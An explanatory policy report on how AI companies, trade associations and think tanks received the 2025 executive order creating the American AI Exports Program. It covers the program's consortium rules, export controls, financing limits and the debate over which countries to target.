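# How industry and export-control analysts received Trump's order on exporting American AI

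## What the order does and how it has been carried out

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025 to help American companies sell artificial intelligence abroad. It put the Commerce Department in charge of the new American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete set of AI products and federal agencies help to sell it. The aims in the order's policy section are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from "our adversaries" (*Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Federal Register, 2025). The officials who run the program name China as an adversary, though the order does not name any.

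A "stack" is the set of technologies that an AI service rests on, from the chips upward. The order divides it into five layers:

1. hardware, meaning chips, servers and accelerators, together with data center storage, cloud services and networking;
2. data pipelines and labeling systems, which prepare the material that models learn from and work on;
3. AI models and systems;
4. security and cybersecurity measures for those models and systems;
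5. applications for particular uses, such as software engineering, education, healthcare or agriculture.

A full-stack package is an offer that covers all five. The order lets only an "industry-led" consortium propose one, a condition that companies came to disagree about. Each proposal must also name its target countries or regions, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help the companies want.

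The Secretary of Commerce picks the winning packages after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. These packages get priority access to federal support, which a group of agencies under the Secretary of State coordinates. The order cites the statutes behind three export and development agencies. The Export-Import Bank can offer direct loans and loan guarantees. The International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes, share in the financing, guarantee credit and insure investors against political risk, such as a foreign government's seizure of their assets. The Trade and Development Agency can pay for technical assistance and feasibility studies. The order provided no new money, and agencies are to use these tools as far as existing law and appropriations allow. The State Department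 is also to write a single government strategy for AI exports, look for foreign regulations that hold back American products, and encourage partner countries to adopt rules that suit those products.

In March 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced that approved consortia might also get priority when the government reviews their export licenses, a benefit that is not in the order.

### Export controls and the abandoned Diffusion Rule

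Export controls require a government license before certain goods or technology may go abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces those on advanced AI chips. Whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, its destination, the user and the use. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell need a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). In November 2026, BIS also restricted chip sales to some overseas data centers that serve such companies over a network.

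In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's term, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule to control where advanced chips went worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, remained largely barred from buying them. The rest, including India, Switzerland and the Gulf states, faced limits on how much computing power they could import. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months, until BIS formally rescinded it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

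The order of July 2025 promotes exports and does not fill that gap. It deals with controls in a single clause, which requires each proposal to comply with them and with the rules on outbound investment and end users. It does not change license requirements, cap the number of chips in a package or sort countries into groups. Chips in a federally backed package therefore need the same licenses as they would without that backing. The bureau that grants those licenses is part of the department that promotes the sale.

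### From the order to the call for proposals

Trump gave Commerce 90 days to set up the program. The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* (2025), a dated list from the Commerce agency that promotes American exports, records the launch on 21 October 2025, the ninetieth day. A week later the agency published a request for comments in the Federal Register, with 28 questions for companies and anyone else with an interest. Several covered issues that people would later argue about. The agency asked whether companies would struggle to assemble all five layers, whether the program should encourage "modularity", and when, if ever, a foreign country's national champion should be allowed in. It also asked about the tradeoffs of choosing many consortia or few.

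Comments were originally due on 28 November. On 17 November Commerce extended the deadline, citing requests from industry, and the comment period closed in December. The chip industry association SEMI filed its comment on 13 December. Commerce received 238 comments.

Commerce addressed modularity in its March 2026 announcement by creating two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that can supply all five layers to any eligible foreign buyer. An on-demand consortium forms around one export opportunity and has to supply only the layers that deal requires. The on-demand option is looser than the order, which requires a full-stack package in every proposal. Commerce accepted applications only from pre-set consortia in the call for proposals that ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and left the on-demand rules for later notices.

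When the call opened, the Department of Commerce published statements from the officials in charge. Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke of sharing "a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" and of cementing America's position as the "indispensable engine" of its partners' AI. These promises are in tension, because AI sovereignty usually means a country's wish to develop, run and govern AI on its own terms, and a country with an indispensable foreign supplier has given up some of that control.

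### The rules for pre-set consortia

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each consortium to have an "anchor member", which leads it, files the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States, and it cannot be the subsidiary of a foreign parent. In every layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. A consortium needs no particular legal structure and has no minimum or maximum size. One member may cover several layers, and a company may join any number of consortia.

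Limits on foreign content vary by layer. For hardware, Commerce presumes that a proposal meets its standard if at least 51 percent of the value comes from manufacturing in the United States, counting American inputs, assembly and related services. It can still reject a package that reaches 51 percent or select one that falls short. The rule for models is stricter, requiring Americans to own and control at least 51 percent of the entity that holds the model's intellectual property. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, an American-owned company can satisfy the rule by deploying, adapting, securing and supporting a model it did not build. Foreign suppliers of data, security and applications face no such ownership threshold.

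No consortium member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a statutory category that includes China, or be under the majority ownership or control of such a country or its nationals. Commerce will also refuse any package that includes an open-weight model from a developer with such ties, so an American company cannot offer a Chinese model by hosting it in the United States. Proposals must disclose any hardware-layer product from a country-of-concern supplier, "whether a consortium member or not", which seems to allow some Chinese components, though not Chinese partners.

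Commerce may let a company from a friendlier country be a package's largest hardware supplier or provide its AI model, but only in "exceptional cases" and only in a package for the company's home country. The notice calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. A French developer, for example, could supply the model in a package for France but not in one for Brazil.

A proposal that passes these tests then goes to what Commerce calls a national interest determination. This is a judgment by the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the other departments, on whether the package would advance the aims of the order. Four factors go into it:

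- compliance with the program's requirements;
- potential to advance the order's policy goals;
- national security posture, which takes in export controls, end users and end uses;
- the design of the package's cybersecurity and its fit with American standards.

Commerce has no scoring formula. The weight of each factor can vary with the proposal and the market, and no single factor is necessarily decisive. Commerce also set no cap on the number of packages and committed to designating every one it finds to be in the national interest. This leaves the department a great deal of discretion, and an applicant would have trouble predicting the result from the text.

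Proposals need little commercial evidence. Letters of intent from buyers are optional, and a consortium need not have a customer in view. None of the four factors is additionality, meaning whether federal support would produce a sale that would not have happened anyway. The notice comes closest in its passage on target markets, which favors a proposal if a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and American engagement could "materially influence" the choice. This is not a requirement, though, and Commerce may designate a package for any foreign market.

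The government also decides what a winner receives. A designated package goes on a public "menu" that American officials show to foreign buyers. It then gets one or more of four benefits: introductions and advocacy with foreign governments, a place at official events, priority in the review of related license applications, and referral to the federal lenders. Commerce does not guarantee the outcome of any of these. The government may still refuse a license, the lenders apply their own underwriting standards, and the department may back a rival, including a company outside the program. Consortium members get no immunity from antitrust law.

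### Seventy-eight applications and 33 packages

Commerce reported 78 applications on 6 July 2026 in the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, told a congressional hearing that this was probably three times his department's internal estimate, according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). He said the applicants included large AI companies as well as small and medium-sized businesses. Staffing and reach also came up at the hearing, because the Foreign Commercial Service, which leads the program's work overseas, has about 200 people and is present at roughly a third of American diplomatic posts. Fogel replied that its offices cover about 95 percent of the world's economic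 output. His reply addresses the program's reach better than it explains how 200 people with other duties will sell dozens of complicated packages.

While applicants waited, the government renamed the program the American SI Exports Program. In an executive order of 29 September 2026, Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", or "SI", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The Commerce office that takes in proposals, formerly the National AI Center, appears on the department's website as the National SI Center.

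Commerce named the first 33 packages on 16 November 2026. It had planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and to decide within 60 calendar days after that, so even the last applicants could have expected an answer in September. The packages are led by 19 anchor companies, several of which lead more than one. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The business-software company Salesforce leads another package. An anchor need not make the chips or models in its package, so the list of anchors does not cover every company whose products are included.

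Salesforce's package shows that a full-stack export does not have to be a data center full of American chips abroad. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), the package runs on Hyperforce, the company's cloud architecture, on infrastructure in the United States. Informatica, a Salesforce subsidiary, handles the data. The models are Salesforce's own xGen family and others from outside suppliers, and customers use them through Agentforce, the company's platform for AI agents. Much of the stack comes from Salesforce and its subsidiary, and the hardware layer is a cloud service. The rules allow both, because the order counts cloud services as part of the hardware layer and Commerce promised to read the layers "expansively".

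Selection gives the 33 access to government help but does not include an export contract. A foreign buyer still has to decide to buy the package.

In the November announcement, Commerce also set 30 November 2026 as the date applications for the on-demand track would open. In early December, it was still unconfirmed whether they had opened.

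## The case made by AI and chip companies

AI companies support the order mainly because they believe countries are choosing their AI suppliers now and will find it hard to switch later. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, made this argument in *Winning the AI race*, his written testimony to a Senate committee in May 2025, two months before the order. He compared AI to electricity, which benefits the countries that use it most widely. He also expected network effects, in which a platform becomes more useful as more people build on it, so a country that standardizes on one platform has reasons to stay with it. Smith concluded that the "fastest first mover" would probably win the contest for international influence. He warned that China was already starting to offer developing countries subsidized access to scarce chips, along with promises of local data centers.

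Dean Ball, the order's main staff author, gave similar reasons in November 2025, after he had left the government. In *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he compared advanced AI to operating systems, where early advantages compound. American companies lead in chip design, cloud computing, models and applications, and the United States and its allies dominate chip manufacturing. Ball doubted that this lead would last forever and wanted the country to use it while it could. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, stated the conclusion most bluntly in its December 2025 filing, *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association*. It argued that if American companies do not meet foreign demand, competitors from countries of concern will.

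### The comparison with Huawei

Companies often support this argument with the history of telephone networks. In Smith's account to the senators, American and European companies such as Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early equipment and defined the international standards. Huawei then invested in its own technology while the Chinese government subsidized its sales, especially in developing countries. Many national networks came to depend on its equipment, and by 2020 the first Trump administration was dealing with the security implications of Huawei's 5G equipment in those networks.

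This history supports only part of the argument. In Smith's account, the Western companies moved first and Huawei still displaced them, so their early lead did not lock customers in. Because Huawei won with subsidized prices, the comparison supports the order's export loans more than it supports speed alone. The present market also looks different. Smith told the same committee that China would struggle to match the scale of American private investment in AI.

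The comparison fits poorer countries best. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), an association of American businesses that trade and invest abroad, made this point in its filing, *American AI Exports Program* (2025). It argued that American and European telecom companies had ceded low-income and lower-middle-income countries to China, which had targeted those countries for infrastructure investment.

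### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI was already selling something close to a full-stack package when Trump signed the order. It had launched OpenAI for Countries eleven weeks earlier, on 7 May (OpenAI, 2025). The program offers governments help with building data centers inside their borders, a version of ChatGPT adapted to local languages and public services, and security for the models and the buildings that house them. OpenAI and local investors would also pay into a fund for the country's start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in the worldwide expansion of Stargate, OpenAI's data center project. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, described the company as providing the engine and countries the steering.

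Ball called this "close to exactly" what he had in mind while the White House was drafting its export strategy. He thought the start-up fund was better than anything the government could feasibly have designed, because it encourages local companies to build on OpenAI's models. In his simplified description, Nvidia provides the chips, the developer Crusoe builds the data center, the cloud company Oracle operates it, and OpenAI uses it and supplies the software. Because OpenAI has its own data-labeling systems, models, cybersecurity measures and applications, the four companies can cover all five layers of the order.

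RTÉ reported that eleven countries had joined by January 2026, each on different terms. Estonia was putting an educational version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools, and OpenAI was working with other companies on data centers in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. The month before, OpenAI (2025) had announced a program for Australia, its first in the Asia Pacific region. In early 2026 OpenAI widened the offer to include health, skills training, cybersecurity and disaster relief. Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus. In November, Abu Dhabi signed four agreements on government services, energy, investment and education, according to the Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*.

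Chile joined on 17 November 2026, the day after Commerce named the first 33 packages. OpenAI said the exports program was supporting the partnership and called itself an "anchor partner" of the program. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that Chile's science ministry and OpenAI will explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants and advise start-ups. The agreement is a non-binding memorandum with no commitment to invest or buy anything, and the two sides have yet to settle what each will provide.

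Ball had written that the main point of the exports program was to get AI data centers built in other countries, but the Chilean memorandum doesn't include any. A government could also drop training courses or ChatGPT subscriptions far more easily than it could replace a telephone network. The number of countries that have signed with OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that those countries are locked in to American technology.

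Expansion abroad will be one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). Partner countries could supply both customers and capital.

OpenAI presented the choice of AI supplier as political in its filing on the exports program. Benjamin Schwartz, its head of infrastructure partnerships and policy, told Commerce that every country would end up on either a Chinese, state-directed stack or a democratic one, according to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative*. OpenAI asked the government to build consortia around the world centered on American companies. Foreign partners would have a stake in the American stack, and American companies in the success of foreign national champions. OpenAI suggested that Commerce's Advocacy Center, which helps American companies compete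 for foreign contracts, oversee the consortia. The company also wanted other countries to align their copyright rules.

The claim that there are only two stacks is hard to reconcile with Ball's reason for requiring a full stack. He feared that the United States would subsidize data centers abroad and their operators would then run Chinese models on American chips. That can happen only if buyers can mix the two stacks. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the technology think tank ITIF, objected to the pitch in its *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program*. It argued that governments will try to build their own AI if they are offered a choice between being America's customer and being China's. It advised Commerce to talk about economic and security benefits and to drop appeals to shared values.

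### Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon

Smith's best-known statements on AI exports predate the order, so they show what Microsoft wanted from export policy, not how it reacted to Trump's plan. In May 2025 he asked the administration to remove the Diffusion Rule's caps on chip shipments but keep its security standards for data centers. He said customers in capped countries, including Poland, India and Israel, feared losing access to American AI and might turn to alternatives. The administration announced that month that it would drop the whole rule.

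Smith returned to the subject on 9 July, two weeks before the order, in a podcast interview that CSIS published as *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith* (2025). He proposed nuclear power as a model for exporting AI safely. More than 50 countries have American nuclear technology under agreements meant to stop them from making bombs or passing material on. He argued that a similar system could work for AI, with American companies and vetted foreign partners running secure data centers. He also called for development finance to bring American AI to Africa before China dominated the market there. The order directed federal lenders to support AI exports but contained no equivalent of the nuclear agreements.

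Since the order, Microsoft has joined the exports program as an anchor company. It evidently values the program's benefits, though it may not like every rule. It has large investments to recover from foreign customers. Smith told the Senate that Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year, more than half of it in the United States, and was building in more than forty countries.

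Neither Microsoft nor Nvidia is confirmed to have filed its own comment on the program, and Washington Technology quoted neither company in its account of the filings. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is best known in this debate for opposing limits on chip sales to China, which the order does not change. Nvidia has an interest in the order because it sells chips to competing cloud and AI model companies and can profit whichever of them wins a foreign contract.

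For chipmakers, though, direct deals between governments may matter more than a place in the program. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American chips (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, filed a comment arguing that American cloud providers should lead consortia because they already operate worldwide and can offer every layer. AWS also supported a "trusted partner" status for consortium members and asked American diplomats to promote lighter AI regulation abroad, Washington Technology reported. A cloud company that leads a package keeps the relationship with the customer and can earn money from several developers' models. The difficulty was fitting such a company into a consortium.

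### The dispute over consortia

Ball said the consortium rule was meant to give foreign governments a simple menu, with a Google option, an OpenAI option and so on. He said it was also meant to recognize that almost no company, except perhaps Google DeepMind, could supply a full stack by itself.

Amazon, for example, works so closely with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that the two design chips together, which makes them look like a natural consortium. But Amazon also offers its own models and those of Anthropic's competitors through its cloud, so it could just as well enter the program as a neutral seller of many models. Ball saw no reason to make Amazon and Anthropic choose between these roles, and wrote that he and his fellow drafters had made a mistake.

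He proposed letting individual companies apply if they could credibly show that they could cover all five layers, with whatever partners a deal required. He thought this would be easy because nearly every company that might qualify already makes such arrangements to build data centers abroad. That is a good argument for simpler rules, but it also raises doubts about how much the program adds to what these companies would do anyway.

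OpenAI had less reason to object, because its arrangement with Nvidia, Crusoe and Oracle already resembles a consortium. The rule is more awkward for companies whose partnerships vary by customer.

The 2026 call for proposals kept the word "consortium" but removed much of the problem by letting companies join as many consortia as they liked. Amazon could join one package built around Anthropic's models and another that offers a choice of models. The main remaining constraint is that each consortium must include the largest supplier in each layer. For example, a cloud company that relies mostly on Nvidia's chips may have to bring Nvidia into its consortium.

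### What the trade associations asked for

The trade associations also wanted flexibility, but they meant different things by it. CCIA's position was closest to Ball's. It wanted capable companies to be able to apply alone, temporary teams to form for single projects, and suppliers of one layer to take part without joining a fixed package. It also wanted companies outside a chosen consortium to have a way to seek equivalent government support.

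The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of all sizes, was more concerned with competition inside each consortium. In its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), the Chamber asked for several providers of similar functions in every layer, so that no supplier had a monopoly within a package. It also wanted few or no domestic-content requirements, and room for trusted companies from allied countries that already had customers in the target market.

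The National Foreign Trade Council wanted Commerce to publish the functions and security a project needed and let customers choose among vendors. It warned that another country's national champion, if shut out of a package, might lobby its government against American AI. It also proposed a list of pre-approved vendors for each layer, so that the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation would not each have to check whether a supplier was American enough.

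The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents software companies, asked for a "flexible and modular approach" when the program launched in October 2025 (Kelley, 2025, *BSA SVP Global Policy Aaron Cooper Commends White House Engagement*). It urged Commerce in a later filing to define the stack broadly and protect competition. BSA (2026) then welcomed the call for proposals on the day it opened.

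Commerce met these requests unevenly:

| Request | Who made it | What Commerce did |
|---|---|---|
| Let one company apply alone | Ball, CCIA | Kept the consortium form but set no minimum size |
| Allow modular packages or teams for single deals | CCIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, National Foreign Trade Council, BSA | Created the on-demand track, due to open on 30 November 2026, five months after the first call closed |
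| Make room for foreign companies | CCIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, National Foreign Trade Council | Admitted them, but let them lead on hardware or provide their own model only in exceptional cases, in their home country |
| Limit domestic-content rules | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Set a 51 percent benchmark for hardware, with discretion to depart from it |
| Speed up export licensing | CCIA, National Foreign Trade Council | Offered priority review to selected packages, with no promise of a license |
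| Help companies outside the chosen consortia | CCIA | Kept the right to support them, without promising equal treatment |

The associations also wanted a longer list of eligible products. CCIA asked Commerce to count AI-enabled devices such as phones and robots, the Chamber wanted on-device computing included, and the NFTC proposed adding generators and cooling equipment. These additions may be sensible, since data centers need power and cooling, but each would also bring more of the associations' members into the program.

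A deeper disagreement concerns where the data centers should be. The NFTC wants foreign governments to accept American cloud services wherever the servers are, including for public-sector work. CCIA and the Chamber likewise oppose laws that require companies to keep data within a country. Ball thought it unrealistic to expect governments to run critical services from abroad, since the United States would probably not accept that for its own. As a compromise, he wanted to use federal loans to make smaller local data centers affordable. The NFTC's approach suits companies that already have servers elsewhere because, unlike Ball's, it doesn't require anyone to pay for new buildings.

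The Center for Data Innovation also worried that American companies could end up having to go through the program before selling abroad. It pointed out that AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI had already launched full-stack deployments overseas without the program. It wanted federal support to go to strategically important countries that companies might ignore, and to projects held back by a lack of finance or political risk.

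Commerce avoided the most direct form of gatekeeping, since companies can still export without joining the program. But giving participants priority in license reviews could disadvantage other companies if officials don't have time to review every application promptly. The center had also wanted Commerce to limit its support to difficult markets, which Commerce did not do.

The center also proposed that the United States and France jointly promote open-weight models developed by Nvidia and the French company Mistral in countries where China is gaining influence. The national-champion exception would not allow this outside France, but an American-owned company could perhaps offer Mistral's models under the call's rules for open-weight models.

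### Support for exports and support for looser controls

The order doesn't change license requirements, so a company can support it without wanting weaker export controls. Anthropic, for instance, told the Commerce Department that it "strongly supports" worldwide adoption of the American stack, but asked for national security guardrails on who could join a consortium. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also stressed the need to keep American AI from foreign adversaries and noted that they continue to try to evade the controls.

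Other groups also used their comments on the program to seek changes to the controls. CCIA opposed requiring chips to carry continuous location tracking or remote "kill switches", arguing that this would raise costs and drive buyers to other suppliers. It also objected to limiting exports to a handful of countries, but it wanted BIS to have enough resources for enforcement and to focus on sales with the greatest risk of diversion. The National Foreign Trade Council sought faster licenses for known and vetted recipients, which could be done without changing which chips require a license.

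Companies also differ on what form controls should take. Smith's proposal to drop quantity caps but keep security standards suits Microsoft, which can spread the cost of compliance across its many data centers. A smaller operator might find the same standards expensive. Limits on quantities and buyers threaten the revenue of a company that sells chips for others to run more directly than security standards do.

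## Analysts who back the aim and fault the design

Most think tanks that have studied the exports program want American AI to spread abroad but doubt that the program's design will do much to help. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), a comment that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) filed with Commerce, calls the program an "ambitious and essential proposal." China makes so few AI chips that it needs them at home, so for now it struggles to export a comparable package, and CNAS wants American companies to take advantage of that time.

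The warmest endorsement is *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration. The institute argues that the country with the most developers and users will win, even if a rival has better technology. It cites mobile phone networks, where a European standard won more than 90 percent of the world market over a technically better American one. It says China already leads in Africa, where the largest smartphone company builds models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones, giving more than 40 percent of African smartphone users a Chinese model by default.

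Within a week of the order, scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave their own views in *Experts React* (2025). James Lewis thought that building the world's AI infrastructure would do more for the American lead than export controls. Kirti Gupta liked the goals but expected the results to depend on funding and on cooperation between agencies. Navin Girishankar called the full-stack package innovative, but worried that the ability to deliver it was scattered across the government.

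### Deals that would have happened anyway

American companies already sell AI in much of the world, so the program's value depends on the sales that only federal support makes possible. Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in Just Security in May 2026 (*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*) that Commerce had no good way to identify those sales. By their account, the call for proposals asks companies what kinds of help they need, and Commerce seems to treat a specific request as a sign of real need, even though any competent applicant can write one. They want Commerce to ask what is blocking a particular deal and how a federal loan or introduction would remove the obstacle, and then check the answer.

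They cite the first project the government marketed under the program, an AI data center in South Korea. South Korea is a close ally with an advanced technology industry and existing American suppliers, so it is hard to see why a sale there needed Washington's help. One project is weak evidence about the rest, but the call's rules would not exclude more like it.

A stricter test would create a different problem. Private investors often have good reasons to turn down the deals that most need public support, and Winter-Levy and Tawil warn that such deals are the most likely to become costly projects of little use. For example, in May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt data center in Kenya, backed by the American and Kenyan governments. Construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly because of weak demand, according to the Institute for Progress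 (IFP), an innovation policy think tank. A project like that could pass a test of additionality and still be a poor use of public money. Erin Murphy, writing in the CSIS collection, saw the same difficulty for the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), whose founding law steers it toward commercially viable private projects in poorer countries, where such projects are scarce.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, thinks buyers need help even when American products are the best available. At a CSIS event a week after Trump signed the order (*Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025), he recalled trying to persuade foreign ministers to replace their Huawei equipment during Trump's first term. Many still wouldn't buy Western technology, he said, because the United States could not put together the right packages.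 Large American companies employ people to compare cloud providers, models and applications and make the sellers compete, but a technology minister does not do this every day, so Kratsios wants to offer something simpler.

This is a good reason to help inexperienced buyers. *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests another: companies may neglect poorer countries because there is less money to make there, even where the United States has a strong foreign policy interest. Neither reason applies to South Korea, though. IAPS also notes that complete packages leave local developers little to build, because the Americans supply everything from the chips to the applications.

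Dean Ball defended federal loans in Hyperdimensional. He argued that in some countries, a supplier cannot enter the market without development finance. In others, companies would build data centers eventually, but a loan would get them built sooner. On this view, a loan can be worth making even if it only speeds up a deal. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment study suggests that companies should be willing to pay at least double American electricity prices to open a data center one year sooner. But a loan saves much less time when a project is waiting for a building permit or a grid connection rather than money.

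IFP proposed a simple measure of additionality that credits the program with a share of each data center's computing power equal to the government's share of the financing. If the government put one dollar into a $10 billion data center, the program would get almost no credit. The formula can mislead because a project may depend on a small guarantee to go ahead, while a large loan may only replace private money. IFP also pointed to the more careful methods of development banks, which consider separately whether public support changed a project's financing, timing or technical quality.

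### How much the government can lend

In mid-2025, the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) had used $34.1 billion of its $135 billion limit on outstanding loans, according to IAPS. DFC had only $11 billion left of its $60 billion limit. IAPS concluded that even if all of this money went to AI, it would not greatly increase the financing available to American companies.

Congress raised DFC's limit to $205 billion later in 2025. IFP adds this to EXIM's remaining $100 billion to get about $305 billion over six years. That probably overstates the available money, because it counts DFC's whole limit, and DFC had already used $49 billion, judging by IAPS's figures. Both lenders also have other priorities. EXIM's leaders have signaled that they could spend all of the $100 billion on energy and critical minerals. By comparison, IFP expected the largest American cloud companies to invest $650 billion in AI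 in 2026 alone.

EXIM also needs Congress to renew its authority by a deadline in December 2026. As of 1 December, lawmakers had not decided whether to extend the bank's remit or close it, according to Fitzgerald's *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline* (2026). Two senators had introduced a ten-year renewal in February, according to *Warner, Cramer Introduce Legislation Reauthorizing EXIM for 10 Years* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. IFP noted that a renewal could also raise the bank's limit to $205 billion. Congress will probably use the annual defense bill, as it did for DFC the year before, according to CSIS's *Energy Considerations for EXIM Reauthorization*. EXIM's chairman wants a simple renewal first, while the White House seems to prefer a more ambitious package. If the bank's authority lapses, the exports program will lose one of its two main lenders weeks after Commerce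 named the first packages.

Some supporters think the program needs much more money. Girishankar called for a far larger fund that would combine DFC's money with that of the big cloud companies. The America First Policy Institute doubts that the present benefits are enough to make large AI companies form consortia for strategic projects. It wants the president or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of the two lenders' limits, or about $75 billion, for the program. Spread over six years, that would be $12.5 billion a year, more than DFC has ever committed to all its projects in a single year.

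The institute also cites the best evidence that export finance can increase exports, a 2025 estimate by Matray and colleagues that each dollar from EXIM causes $4.50 of extra American exports. But that estimate is for EXIM's lending in general. The biggest AI companies have far more capital of their own than most exporters do, so a federal loan may do less to increase their exports.

Better financing terms may matter as much as more money. In *The Other AI Race*, published two days before the order, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) asked EXIM to loosen its rules on American content, because AI projects draw on suppliers in many countries. EXIM has since done so for AI products that Commerce designates. Under its ExportSI Initiative, EXIM can count some foreign content toward the amount it finances, which increases its support by about a third in its example. It also accepts a simple statement from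 the exporter in place of detailed certification. These changes give companies a reason to seek a designation, at least while EXIM can still lend.

### Which countries should come first

Commerce named no target countries in its call for proposals. Winter-Levy and Tawil inferred that the department had no view, did not want to defend one in public, or meant to leave the choice to industry. They want Commerce to publish a list of large, strategically important countries that could become dependent on Chinese technology.

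Lu and Winter-Levy would concentrate on a few countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. These countries want advanced AI but can't afford to build all of it themselves, and most have the electricity and internet connections to serve their neighbors too. American cloud companies are already interested in several of them, so a little public money might attract a lot of private money. Nigeria is more of an exception, because in mid-2025 no large American cloud company had a full-scale data center there, even though the country has over 19,000 technology start-ups and may have the world's third-largest population by 2050.

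To choose priority countries, IFP looked for those with more than 50 million people, a projected 2030 GDP above $150 billion and a high score on an index of Chinese technological influence. Excluding American adversaries and close allies left eleven countries. IFP then removed Mexico, where American influence is already strong, and Pakistan, which may be too close to China. Its priorities include Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, along with smaller deals in Thailand and the Philippines, where Chinese investment has been lower, so American support might make more difference.

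The clearest disagreement is over India. Lu and Winter-Levy include it partly because American companies want to invest there. IFP leaves it out because those companies are going anyway and China is not a major competitor there. IFP also opposes subsidies for Europe, where American companies already lead, and for the Gulf, where they are expanding quickly. IFP's approach makes more sense if the purpose is to change what gets sold, but Lu and Winter-Levy's choice carries less risk of a data center going unused.

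Both lists have an obvious weakness, because large countries with a choice of suppliers tend to avoid committing to one. Brazil has moved closer to China on technology, and Huawei helped build Indonesia's telephone networks. Lu and Winter-Levy accept this weakness because the alternative is to settle for smaller and less influential countries such as Costa Rica and Uruguay. Chile, OpenAI's partner since November, is closer to that group, with a population well below IFP's threshold.

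The Center for Data Innovation warned against automatically favoring countries that are both commercially attractive and strategically important. Such a country might bring only modest gains of each kind. The government could do better by supporting one country that offers a large commercial benefit and another that offers a large strategic one.

There is a reasonable case for not publishing a list of target countries. Biden's Diffusion Rule alienated allies such as Portugal by putting them in a lower group, as the America First Policy Institute complains. Governments that want to stay neutral may also dislike being named as countries to win from China. CNAS suggested presenting the program as open to everyone while concentrating scarce resources on swing markets where companies may invest too little. Commerce could do this by designating packages freely and being selective about loans and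 diplomats' time. But companies would still need some private guidance, and Winter-Levy and Tawil saw no sign that most were getting it.

### What countries want from AI sovereignty

Many of the countries on these lists want American technology without depending on the United States. In the CSIS collection, Noam Unger and Madeleine McLean criticized the administration's approach for overlooking developing countries' demand for sovereign AI. They also thought the order ignored practical limits, such as shortages of electricity and digital skills, while the administration was cutting the foreign aid staff who knew most about them.

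The administration has since adopted the term "sovereignty", but defines it as owning and using the best technology, which in practice means American technology. Ruby Scanlon and Vivek Chilukuri reject this definition in CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). They argue that foreign governments would rather define sovereignty for themselves, and that the program should offer these governments four commitments: security, resilience, openness and partnership.

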